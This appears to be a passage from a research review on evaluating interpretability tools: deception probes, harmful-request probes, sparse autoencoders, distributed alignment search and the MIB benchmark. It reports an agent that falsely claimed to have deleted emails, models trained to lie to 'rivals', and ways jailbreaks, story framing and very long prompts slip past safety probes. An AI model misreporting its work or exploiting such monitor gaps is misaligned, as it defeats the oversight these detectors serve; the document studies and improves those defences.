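The definition of a lie also affects whether the low scores count as failures. The team counts an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant, so a model playing a flat-earther counts as lying whenever it says the Earth is flat. A probe for the intention to deceive might reasonably not flag this, since the model is doing what the prompt asked. But the false statement does the same damage to a user who sees only the answer, whether or not the model intended to deceive.

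### When "true" and "prescribed" are the same label

A very low truth score from a probe may not mean that a deceptive model has hidden what it knows. Researchers have shown that a model can learn to evade a probe if its training penalises detection, but *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows that the training labels alone make another explanation possible.

He uses a small game in which the system prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the user introduces themselves as an ally or a rival and asks for the bit. The model should tell an ally the truth and give a rival the opposite. Each trial therefore has a true answer and a prescribed answer.

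| Speaker | True answer | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

Suppose a researcher trains a truth probe only on conversations with allies, where the model is expected to be honest. In every training example, the true answer is also the prescribed one. A probe for the prescribed answer, trained on the same activations, would have the same labels, so the same fitting procedure would return the same weights. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing.

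The two names lead to opposite predictions about rivals. On rival trials, every trial whose true answer is 1 has a prescribed answer of 0, and vice versa, so switching from one label to the other reverses every comparison that the AUROC counts. Counting ties as half, this gives

AUROC(prescribed) = 1 − AUROC(true)

In an invented example with four rival trials, a probe gives scores of 0.1 and 0.3 to the two trials where the true bit is 1, and 0.2 and 0.9 to the two where it is 0. The true-1 trial scores higher in only one of the four possible pairs (0.3 against 0.2), so the AUROC for truth is 0.25. The prescribed answer is the opposite bit in each trial, so the same scores rank the other three pairs correctly for it, giving an AUROC of 0.75. Reporting that a truth probe scored 0.25 on rival trials is therefore equivalent to reporting that a prescribed-answer probe scored 0.75.

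Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B with rewards until it gave every rival the wrong answer. A probe trained only on allies then had an average AUROC for truth of 0.006 on rivals, across three training runs. A probe trained on both allies and rivals, so that the true bit and the model's answer sometimes differed, scored 1.000 on the same rival trials. The first probe's low score was therefore not evidence that deception training had destroyed or hidden the model's knowledge of the bit. Adding rivals to the training data helped here in the same way that adding negated sentences helped truth probes.

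The equation doesn't predict whether an ally-trained probe will reverse. Two other models learned to give rivals the same answer whatever the secret bit was, and their ally-trained probes scored 0.815 and 0.969 on rivals, so those probes still tracked the truth. Finding out which label a probe follows requires data on which the labels disagree.

A good validation score doesn't guarantee that a probe will work on rivals either. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 versions of the instruction to deceive rivals and trained a new probe for each version, using only ally trials. The new probes' truth scores on rivals ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. A probe trained under a separate reference instruction and then left unchanged scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on all 14 versions, so the low scores don't show that some wordings made the model hide the bit. In the most extreme case, the new probe and the unchanged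 one both classified every held-out ally trial correctly, but they scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same rival trials.

One limit is that the prompt states the bit, so the mixed probe may be reading a copy of the prompt instead of something the model believes. Jayabahu also tried a version in which the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities. A mixed probe on Gemma still read the bit perfectly, though only in the later layers, but no model in that version learned through rewards to deceive rivals reliably. Mixed training also used about twice as many examples, and it requires labelled examples of deception, which a developer may not have if nobody has caught the model lying. Jayabahu doesn't claim that aliasing caused the earlier failures, such as the 0.374 on MASK. His argument shows only that a score below 0.5 isn't enough to conclude that a model has lost or hidden the truth.

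### A high AUROC with few detections

Another weakness of AUROC for evaluating lie detectors is that it averages over every possible threshold, while a monitor has to use one. Suppose a probe scores 100 honest replies and 10 lies, and every lie scores above 95 of the honest replies and below the other 5. The AUROC is 0.95, since a lie outranks an honest reply in 95% of pairs. If the developer sets the threshold so that only one honest reply in 100 triggers an alarm, the probe catches none of the lies. If the threshold allows five false alarms in 100, it catches all of them. The five highest-scoring honest replies have little effect on the AUROC, but they prevent the probe from catching any lies at the stricter threshold.

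Strict thresholds matter because lies may be rare. If 10 of 10,000 replies are lies, a false-alarm rate of 5% produces about 500 false alarms, and even 1% produces about 100.

Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDecept*, found this pattern in practice. They gave AI agents everyday tasks in simulated email, shopping and payment apps, with obstacles or conflicting instructions. A language model then compared each agent's final report with the record of its actions. One agent used up its query quota without deleting any emails but reported that it had deleted all the eligible ones. The team trained probes on GLM-4.7-Flash, a separate open model, as it processed the transcripts, then tested the probes on runs by Google's Gemini models.

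| What the probe looked for | AUROC | Caught at 1% false alarms | Caught at 2% | Caught at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claims (37 runs) | 0.979 | 18.9% | 56.8% | 100% |
| False claims, omissions or evasive wording (39 runs) | 0.943 | 17.9% | 35.9% | 74.4% |

The probe for false claims had an AUROC of 0.979 and caught 7 of 37 cases at the strictest threshold and all 37 at the loosest. With so few cases, these detection rates are rough. The probe also read the activations of a model that was only processing someone else's report. The false-alarm rates understate how often the probe would flag an honest run, because the team counted false alarms per turn but detections per run. The agents' runs averaged 16 turns. If false alarms were independent, a rate of 1% per turn would flag about 15% of honest runs of that length.

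Many studies of deception probes rely mainly on AUROC. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) uses it as the primary measure because it doesn't depend on a threshold, and leaves tests at strict false-alarm rates to future work. Natarajan's team cites a rise in AUROC from 0.374 to 0.697 on MASK as evidence that matched probes substantially reduce false positives. A higher AUROC alone doesn't establish this, because a probe can rank more pairs of honest and deceptive answers correctly and still give its highest scores to honest answers.

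## Harmful-request detectors and sparse autoencoder features on new kinds of input

Developers also use probes to detect requests for help with hacking or weapons before a chatbot answers. A probe adds little computation because it uses activations the model computes anyway. Like the deception probes, these detectors receive inputs that their training data did not cover, and some users look for wording that will get past them.

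An ordinary linear probe has a weight for each of several thousand activations, which gives it many ways to learn a spurious pattern. Several research groups hoped that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) would reduce this problem. Researchers can pick the few SAE features that differ most between harmful and harmless prompts and train a small classifier on those alone. If the features represent real concepts, the classifier should be less likely to learn accidental patterns, and people can check the features by reading their labels.

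### Unseen jailbreaks

In *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*, a March 2025 post from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained probes on Gemma 2 9B to detect harmful intent. The harmful prompts came from HarmBench, a safety benchmark, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions.

To make the task harder, harmful prompts were combined with jailbreaks, which are pieces of text meant to stop a model from refusing, such as a request to play a character in a television show. Harmful-looking text was also placed inside innocent tasks, such as counting the words in it. The out-of-distribution (OOD) set had 3,850 examples from other datasets, with two jailbreaks and two innocent tasks that were absent from the probes' training data.

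The linear probe on raw activations had an AUROC of 1.0 on held-out prompts and 0.999 on the out-of-distribution (OOD) set. A probe on the single best sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature could not fit the training data. An SAE probe with about 20 features was nearly perfect on held-out prompts but clearly worse on the OOD set, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

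The team also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations. It scored about 0.002 below the ordinary probe on held-out prompts and 0.048 below it on the OOD set, so the information the SAE lost mattered mostly on new data. Smith and colleagues suggest several other reasons for the result. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or the SAE may not have learned the right ones. An SAE may also represent spurious features as cleanly as real ones, in which case limiting a probe to a few features would not favour the real ones.

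In an early version of the data, one of the SAE features that best separated the two classes responded to question marks, because only the harmless prompts included questions. The team found this by reading the features and removed such formatting differences before training any of the final probes. Without this step, the linear probe would presumably have learned them too. Its success therefore shows that a simple probe can handle new jailbreaks after training on cleaned data that already includes several other jailbreaks.

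The team lowered the priority of fundamental SAE research for the time being. They say the probing result alone would not have led them to do this, but other groups had also found SAEs disappointing for probing, steering and removing knowledge from models. They still expected SAEs to be useful for some tasks, such as investigating strange model behaviour.

### A living-room feature that responds only to English

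Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) reported one of those other results in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, which shares two authors with the DeepMind post. They collected 113 classification datasets and made or found shifted versions of eight. Three of the shifted versions were in another language, three had altered names or cartoon characters in place of historical figures, and two were harder tests of grammar and logical entailment.

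Plain logistic regression on Gemma 2 9B's activations usually beat a probe on sparse autoencoder features when both were trained on the original data and tested on 300 shifted examples per dataset.

To find out why, they first checked for spurious features. For three of the shifted tasks, they took the eight features that differed most between the classes, had one language model label each feature, and had another rank the labels by relevance. Keeping only the most relevant feature raised the AUROC by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another. On the third, classifying whether a historical figure was a politician, the paper reports an increase of 0.077. This was probably meant to be a decrease, since the paper concludes that the task needs all eight features. The gains were much smaller than the drop in AUROC from the original data to the shifted data, so spurious features weren't the main problem.

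The relevant features didn't transfer. In the task of detecting the phrase "living room", the top-ranked feature, labeled "mentions of living rooms", scored 0.99 on the English sentences and 0.64 on French translations. When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the phrase into 15 languages, the feature was most active on the English version and inactive on the French one. An accurate label would have been "mentions of living rooms in English", but nobody could have known that from English examples.

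### Features that existed but that the search missed

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* reports more mixed results. The researchers trained probes to detect whether a question is answerable, using questions about short passages. The unanswerable questions ask for something the passage doesn't mention. On new questions of this kind, the best single SAE features in Gemma 2 reached an accuracy of about 0.8, and linear probes about 0.9.

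They then tried other kinds of question. Several SAE features and the linear probe did well on prompts that give the values of two variables and ask for a calculation that may include a third, unknown one. On questions about the age of a person who may or may not be famous, a few SAE features did fairly well and the linear probe did badly. The SAE features did badly on a set of yes/no questions.

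The SAE contained features that worked on the yes/no, equation and celebrity questions, but the search on the original questions had picked different ones. Adding more features improved accuracy on the original kind of question, but on the other kinds it did no better than the best single feature. A researcher with labelled data from only one source may therefore be unable to tell which of several good features will transfer.

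### New combinations of known concepts

In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) argue that both kinds of probe can fail when familiar concepts occur together in a new way. Models seem to represent more concepts than they have activations, so the directions for different concepts must overlap. The overlap is harmless until two concepts that never occurred together in training partly cancel each other out.

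In a small invented example, a model has only two activations and three concepts, with the directions (1, 0) for weapons, (0, 1) for fiction and (−1, −1) for code. Each text contains at most two concepts, with strengths from 0 to 1, and the activations are the sum of each concept's direction times its strength. A probe is trained to detect whether the strength of "weapons" is above 0.5, on texts that combine weapons with fiction or fiction with code.

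| Text | Weapons | Fiction | Code | Activations | Is the first activation above 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0 | (0.9, 0.4) | yes (correct) |
| Training | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | (−0.8, −0.2) | no (correct) |
| New combination | 0.9 | 0 | 0.8 | (0.1, −0.8) | no (wrong) |

Checking whether the first activation is above 0.5 is the only linear rule that gives the right answer for every possible training text, so perfect training leads to the wrong answer on the third text. The activations still contain the information needed for the right answer, because weapons at 0.9 and code at 0.8 is the only permitted combination that adds up to (0.1, −0.8). But finding that combination requires searching for the few concepts that explain the activations, which a weighted sum can't do.

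In simulations with up to 10,000 concepts, this kind of search was correct about 97% of the time on new combinations when it had the true directions. When it had to learn the directions from data, it did better than a linear probe with up to 500 concepts (0.92 against 0.83) but worse with more. SAEs did no better than linear probes, mainly because they had learned substantially wrong directions.

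All the evidence on new combinations comes from artificial data. The tests on real models, Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B, were in-distribution because no public benchmark holds out particular combinations of concepts. The DeepMind test comes fairly close to testing new combinations, since it attached unfamiliar jailbreaks to harmful requests, and the linear probe handled those almost perfectly. Failure on new combinations is possible in real models, but nobody has shown how common it is.

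### Probes that missed almost every harmful request

Other harmful-request probes did far worse than DeepMind's. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained linear classifiers on the last token's activations in seven models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. The harmless prompts came from Alpaca, and the harmful ones from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. All the classifiers were more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts. The team also tested them on three new datasets, two with only harmful prompts (HarmBench and AdvBench) and one with only harmless prompts (Dolly). For three of the models, the table gives the percentage of prompts the classifier labelled correctly.

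| Model | Harmful training prompts | Held-out | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | BeaverTailsEval | 100.0 | 79.2 | 16.5 | 21.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 89.8 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.5 | 86.0 | 29.0 | 41.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 94.2 | 7.5 | 15.2 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6 | 84.0 | 30.5 | 43.4 |
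| Qwen2.5 14B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 89.0 | 2.0 | 2.3 |

These accuracies depend on a cut-off, unlike DeepMind's AUROC of 0.999, but a badly placed cut-off probably doesn't explain them. The Gemma probe trained on ForbiddenQuestions flagged 10.2% of the harmless Dolly prompts and none of the harmful HarmBench prompts, so a lower cut-off would have added false alarms along with any detections.

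Sentence form may explain part of this. Smith's team noticed that HarmBench consists of instructions, while ForbiddenQuestions, as its name suggests, consists of questions. Alpaca, the source of the harmless prompts, is mostly instructions. A probe that learned to treat questions as harmful and instructions as harmless would do well on held-out prompts but miss nearly all of HarmBench.

Wang and colleagues did not test that explanation separately, but they found other signs that the probes relied on surface patterns. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases was also more than 95% accurate on most of the original datasets. The team had GPT-4o rewrite harmful prompts into harmless ones with the same structure, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". Probes trained on the harmful originals labelled only 8% to 37% of the rewritten prompts as harmless. They also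 labelled as harmful 40% to 80% of a set of innocent questions with alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process".

When GPT-4o paraphrased the harmless versions to change their structure, accuracy rose to between 82.7% and 100%. The paper treats this as confirmation that the probes had learned the structure of the prompts, but a probe that labels every unfamiliar prompt harmless would also do well on this test, and the table shows probes doing almost exactly that.

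The models could recognise harmful requests, however. When the researchers asked three of the models directly, they classified at least 96.5% of the prompts in each dataset correctly. Neither the layer nor the type of classifier made much difference to the probes. The training data is probably the more important difference from the DeepMind experiment. Smith's team had removed the formatting differences and trained on harmful-looking text in harmless tasks, which makes surface patterns less useful to a probe.

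### From short prompts to very long ones

Input length can also make a probe fail, even if the harmful request stays the same. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on only fairly short inputs to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in Gemini 2.5 Flash. They then tested the probes on long prompts, placing attack requests before, after or among the contents of several code repositories. The harmless long prompts, made in a similar way, averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

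| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over all tokens | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe (learns which tokens to weight) | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 11.37% | 1.73% | 13.55% |
| Attention probe, highest ten-token window | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Attention probe also trained on long prompts | 9.40% | 1.34% | 1.17% |
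| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked directly | 8.58% | 6.06% | 0.7% |

The linear probe scores each token and averages the scores, so it can miss a short harmful request in a long document. Suppose each of the 20 tokens in a request scores 5 and every other token scores −1. The average is 2 in a 40-token prompt, which the probe flags, but almost exactly −1 in a 900,000-token prompt, which it misses.

Taking the highest score instead of the average solves this problem but can cause false alarms on long prompts. If one harmless token in 100,000 scores above the cut-off, a prompt of 900,000 tokens will contain about nine of them. The third row shows a version of this trade-off, with few missed attacks but many false alarms. The team selected the design in the fourth row, which calculates a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and uses the highest result. This reduces the effect of a single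 odd token and prevents the rest of the document from diluting the request.

Kramár and colleagues found that training the attention probe on long prompts worked about as well but was 22 times as expensive, because the activations for inputs of up to a million tokens don't fit in the chips' memory.

Under other shifts, their new design still missed 26.25% of attacks that built up over several turns of conversation and 42.46% of those that Gemini 2.5 Pro had disguised as part of a story. The averaged linear probe missed 70.48% of attacks with publicly known jailbreaks, compared with 2.41% for the selected design. In DeepMind's earlier post, by contrast, a linear probe handled new jailbreaks almost perfectly. One likely reason for the difference is that the earlier training data included some jailbreaks, while this data included none. Attack requests also resemble ordinary questions about computer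 security, and the team chose cut-offs that strongly discouraged false alarms on everyday prompts.

Google has since deployed probes in Gemini that draw on this work. The researchers recommend combining a probe with a language model that judges only the uncertain cases. Sending the language model about 8% of prompts gave a lower error than either method alone, although the error bars were wide.

### Detecting known concepts and discovering unknown ones

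Some researchers thought that the DeepMind experiment tested SAEs for the wrong thing. Unlike a probe, an SAE can be trained without labelled examples of a known concept, and it can reveal concepts that nobody thought to look for. Sam Marks, who wrote the study of city statements with Tegmark, argued in an online exchange about the post that even a perfect SAE might not produce probes that transfer better. He thought the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, which isn't a claim about SAEs.

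Marks thinks a fairer test would have people read the features and decide which ones a classifier may use. The pruning experiment by Kantamneni and colleagues was similar but used a language model instead of people, and it helped only a little on two of three tasks. A member of the DeepMind team replied to Marks that detecting harmful intent is a task people care about, so it counts against SAEs if linear probes can do it and SAEs can't, but agreed that most of the impressive uses of SAEs were in discovery.

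The question-mark feature in DeepMind's data is one such discovery, and Kantamneni and colleagues found another. One of their datasets asks whether a text was written by a person or by ChatGPT, and a single SAE feature that responded mostly to punctuation reached an AUROC of 0.82. The AI texts were more likely to end with a full stop and the human ones with a space. The ordinary probe also responded most strongly to punctuation when the researchers ran it on 2.8 million tokens of other text, so an SAE can make spurious features easier to notice but isn't the only way to find them.

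In *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025), Goodfire describes a detector that it built with Rakuten to find personal information, such as names and addresses, in English and Japanese messages to Rakuten's AI agents. For privacy reasons, the companies trained the detector on artificial messages and then tested it on real ones. Goodfire says that its SAE probes found more of the personal information in the real messages than probes on raw activations did, and that Rakuten deployed them.

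Goodfire develops interpretability tools, so it has an interest in the result. The result surprised the company because earlier studies had found the opposite. Goodfire suggests that the shift from artificial to real data may have been larger than in those studies, and that its SAE, which had fewer features than most, may have split concepts less finely. The task was also different, since the probes had to label each token instead of a whole prompt. Goodfire cut the messages into pieces of at most 128 tokens, which avoids the length problem that made the linear probe on Gemini fail. A smaller language model that the companies had fine-tuned for the task matched the SAE probes when a detector had to mark exactly the right tokens, and beat them when marking half of those tokens was enough.

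## Benchmarks that test interpretability methods on held-out data

Most of the studies so far tried one or two methods on data that the same team had chosen. A benchmark gives every method the same training data and scores it on test data it has not seen. This will catch a method that relies on quirks of its training prompts, but it may miss one that changes the model's output in a way the model never uses itself, so a benchmark needs another safeguard against that.

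### Changing the output through an unused pathway

Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for the direction that represents one variable, such as which of two people a sentence mentions first. It runs the model on two prompts that differ in that variable and copies the value along a candidate direction from one prompt's activations to the other's. It then adjusts the direction until the copying makes the model answer as if the variable had changed. If *a* and *b* are the activations on prompts A and B, and *v* is a direction of length 1, the patched activation for prompt B is

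*b* + (*a* · *v* − *b* · *v*) *v*

DAS can find a direction that passes this test for the wrong reason. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a network small enough to work through by hand. The network turns an input *x* into three hidden numbers, (*x*, 0, *x*), and outputs the third minus twice the second, which is always *x*. All the information reaches the output through the third number, because the output ignores the first and the second is zero for every input.

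The table shows what happens when prompt B has the input 1, prompt A has the input 5, and a researcher patches from A into B.

| What the researcher patches | Hidden numbers for B | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The first number | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The second number | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The third number | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The direction (1, −1, 0), scaled to length 1 | (3, −2, 1) | 5 |

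The last patch appears to work as well as the correct one, but it combines two numbers that do nothing on their own. The first number differs between the prompts, and the patch transfers half of that difference into the second number. This sets the second number to −2, a value no real input would produce, and the output then depends on it. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion because the patch creates a pathway instead of finding the one the network uses.

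### A held-out template that did not expose the problem

The team found the same effect in GPT-2 small on the indirect object identification (IOI) task. They used DAS to look for directions that carry the position signal the S-Inhibition heads send to the name movers. They looked for one direction in the feed-forward block of layer 8, which has no known role in the task, and another in the residual stream after that layer. They trained both directions on two templates and tested them on a third, with new names, objects and places.

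| What the team patched | Fall in logit difference | Prompts on which the preferred name flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole feed-forward block | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in that block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction, without the part that cannot affect the output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction, without the part that the name movers ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

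A fall of more than 100% means that the model on average came to prefer the wrong name. Patching the whole feed-forward block slightly strengthened the right answer, but patching one direction inside it removed almost half of the logit difference. Most of that effect depended on a part of the direction that the block's output weights discard, like the first number in the small network. When the team removed the equivalent part of the residual stream direction, its effect shrank only a little.

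The 46.7% was measured on a template held out from DAS training, so an ordinary held-out test would not have shown that the direction was an artefact. The team also replaced the block's weights with random ones and found a direction with a stronger effect. This suggests that the direction depends more on the block's place in the network than on what the block has learned.

Makelov and colleagues found a stronger version of the illusion with facts. They took 40 pairs of prompts, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", and fitted a separate direction in GPT-2 XL to each pair. Patching along these directions often changed the answer to the other prompt's answer, while patching the whole block barely changed the logit difference. They suggest that the illusion is strongest when distributed alignment search (DAS) overfits a small dataset.

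Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, rejected the label "illusion" and criticized the experiments. Their clearest objection was that the experiments on facts tested each direction on the same pair of prompts used to train it. The direction only had to learn to return the other prompt's answer, they argued, so the test provides no interesting evidence about how the model stores facts. They recommended training on many examples and testing on different ones.

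They also think 4.2% amounts to finding nothing. In their own study of a simple reasoning task in the chat model Alpaca, patching produced the predicted answer about 85% of the time, even on out-of-domain tests. A large fall in the logit difference can also leave the answer unchanged. If the model's probability for the right name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference halves but the model still chooses that name. Makelov and colleagues answer that several heads send and read the position signal, so patching one component can matter without changing the answer. The direction would therefore do badly on a benchmark that counts changed answers but get a respectable score on one that measures logit differences.

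The reply also argues that the check for illusions rejects correct directions. In the small network, the third number is the right place to patch, but the part of its direction that the output can read is (0, −0.4, 0.2), and patching along that part moves the output from 1 to only 1.8. Doing the same for the false direction moves it to 2.6, so the check does not distinguish the two directions in this network. According to the reply, the original code rescales the readable part to length 1, which would make the gap larger. In this network, rescaling brings the output to 5 for both directions. The evidence from GPT-2 small is stronger because it also includes the whole-block patch and the random weights.

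Atticus Geiger, who helped develop DAS, is an author of both the reply and the published version of the paper it criticizes. That version recommends using such methods in the residual stream, where a patch cannot easily activate a parallel pathway, and checking more than the final output. The reply's experiments support that location: 70% of answers changed as predicted in the residual stream, compared with 4% in the feed-forward block.

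### What MIB holds out

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*), which has two tracks. One compares methods for finding circuits, and the other methods for finding a variable inside the activations. The benchmark uses GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B.

Each main task has training data, validation data for choosing settings, and two test sets, one public and one private. Researchers never see the private set. They upload their circuits or directions, and the organisers' system scores them on it. The variable track also includes part of RAVEL, a 2024 benchmark by Huang and colleagues for separating the attributes of an entity, such as a city's country and language.

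| Task | Training examples | Public and private test examples | What is new in the test | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 10,000 | 1,000 and 1,000 | Templates, names, objects and places | The kind of sentence |
| Addition of numbers up to 99 | 34,400 | 1,000 and 1,000 | Examples | Six templates |
| Subtraction of numbers up to 99 | 17,400 | 1,000 and 1,000 | Examples | Six templates |
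| Multiple-choice questions about colours | 110 | 50 and 50 | Questions | Question format |
| ARC, easier science questions | 2,251 | 1,188 and 1,188 | Questions | Four-choice format |
| ARC, harder science questions | 1,119 | 586 and 586 | Questions | Four-choice format |
| RAVEL, attributes of cities | 100,000 | 1,000 in total | Examples | Country, continent and language |

ARC here is the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, a set of school science questions. The IOI split requires the most generalization to new wording. Mueller and colleagues divided its 43 templates, 166 names, 319 objects and 247 places among four sets with no overlap, so each set has about 11 templates. A circuit that depended on a particular phrasing should therefore do worse on the test sets.

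### Circuits on the private test set

To score a method for finding circuits, the team builds circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them. Connections outside the circuit carry activations from a paired prompt, such as a three-name IOI prompt. For each size, the team calculates

faithfulness = (circuit − empty circuit) ÷ (full model − empty circuit)

where each term is a logit difference and the empty circuit has every component ablated. Averaging over sizes means that a method can't win by choosing a convenient one.

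The benchmark has two summary scores because researchers use "faithfulness" for two goals. The circuit performance ratio (CPR), which is useful for finding components that help with a task, is the average faithfulness, so higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD), which is useful for explaining what the model does, is the average gap between faithfulness and 1, so 0 is best. A circuit that outperforms the model, as the original IOI circuit did on TripleIO prompts, has a high CPR but a poor CMD. One method reached a CPR of 3.20 on IOI in Gemma-2 2B, which means its circuits' logit differences were about three times the full model's, measured from the empty circuit.

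The next table compares CMD on the two test sets for EAP, a fast gradient method, and EAP-IG, a slower and usually more accurate version.

| Task and model | Random circuits, public | EAP, public | EAP, private | EAP-IG, public | EAP-IG, private |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.75 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| IOI, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.72 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Colours, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.73 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
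| Colours, Llama-3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Easier ARC, Llama-3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Harder ARC, Llama-3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

EAP-IG's private score was within 0.01 of its public score in all 11 combinations of task and model. This is good evidence that its circuits carry over to new examples, and on IOI to new templates and names. Méloux and colleagues found low overlap between resampled circuits, but this doesn't conflict with the EAP-IG result because CMD doesn't measure which connections a circuit contains. EAP held up on IOI but did noticeably worse on the private version of the easier science questions.

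These averages don't show whether a circuit reproduces the model's mistakes, which *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* tested separately on MIB tasks. The scoring also favours methods that find circuits using the same kind of ablation as the test. On IOI in GPT-2 small, EAP had a CMD of 0.03 when it compared paired prompts and 0.29 when it used average activations. Mueller and colleagues expected this difference because the benchmark tests circuits with paired prompts.

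In one test, MIB trained a small model to perform IOI with a circuit specified in advance, then calculated each method's AUROC for ranking that circuit's connections above the others. EAP-IG, which estimates each connection's effect, scored 0.71 or 0.81, depending on the version. Measuring each effect exactly scored 0.28, below the 0.44 for random circuits, although it had the best CMD on IOI in GPT-2 small. MIB ran the exact method on fewer examples because it is slow, and measuring connections one at a time can miss effects that appear only when several change together. A low CMD on one model is therefore weak evidence that a method finds the right connections.

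### Finding a variable in the activations

The second track starts with a proposed algorithm, such as adding numbers by carrying the one. Suppose the model is adding 17 and 25. A method replaces the part of the model's activations that supposedly holds the carried one with the corresponding part from 30 + 47, where nothing is carried. If the method has found the right part, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. The score is the percentage of prompt pairs for which the model gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

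RAVEL's prompts about cities also test whether a method changes only the attribute it targets. Suppose a method replaces the "country" part of the activations for Paris with the same part for Tokyo. The model should now place Paris in Japan, but should still say that it is in Europe. Half of the test prompts ask about the targeted attribute, and half ask about another one. Copying everything from Tokyo would get the first half right and most of the second half wrong, for a score of around 50%. This partly answers Wu's objection, because a direction that just returns the other prompt's answer can't score well.

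DAS learns one or more new directions for each variable. The other methods use the training data only to choose among existing units, such as activation dimensions or sparse autoencoder (SAE) features. The table gives the percentages for Llama-3.1 8B, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

| Variable | DAS | Ordinary dimensions | SAE features | All activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
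| Position of the right answer, colour questions | 77 (91) | 66 (73) | 58 (65) | 46 (68) |
| Position of the right answer, easier ARC | 74 (84) | 69 (82) | 55 (67) | 47 (72) |
| A city's continent | 75 (83) | 68 (80) | 64 (72) | 53 (62) |
| A city's country | 58 (64) | 53 (59) | 50 (57) | 47 (53) |
| A city's language | 63 (70) | 58 (64) | 55 (57) | 47 (57) |
| Carrying the one | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 38 (55) | 35 (45) |

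SAE features did worse than the activation dimensions they were supposed to improve on in all six rows. On Gemma-2 2B, their averages were also lower, though they scored one point higher at the best layer for three variables. The SAEs were general-purpose ones from public collections, so an SAE trained for these tasks might do better. Simple baselines also outperformed SAEs in AxBench, a 2025 benchmark for steering methods, and SAE features did worse than a simpler alternative when DeepMind probed for harmful requests.

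DAS's lead is less surprising, as Mueller and colleagues acknowledge, because it is the only method compared that uses labels for the variable to build its features. It also trains on the same quantity that the benchmark reports, so a high score would not rule out an unused pathway of the kind Makelov's team found. MIB reduces that risk by applying the methods mostly to the residual stream, but the scoring itself does not address it.

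Some variables may not exist in the models in the form the researchers proposed. The results for carrying the one were at chance on Gemma-2 2B and only slightly encouraging on Llama-3.1 8B. The models may not use an algorithm that carries the one, or they may represent the step in a way no set of directions captures.

For IOI, the team tried to separate the position and name signals in GPT-2 small's S-Inhibition heads, and measured how far the model's logit difference was from the algorithm's prediction. DAS had the lowest mean squared error, 2.20 for position and 2.08 for the name, compared with 2.45 and 2.82 for swapping whole heads. The separation is still rough, because a mean squared error of 2.20 corresponds to a typical error of about 1.5, and the logit difference in Wang's prompts averaged only 3.56.

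### The BlackboxNLP shared task

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a shared task, which is a competition in which research teams work on the same problem and data. It used MIB and was organised with a workshop on analysing language models. Three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits, and one team entered two for finding variables.

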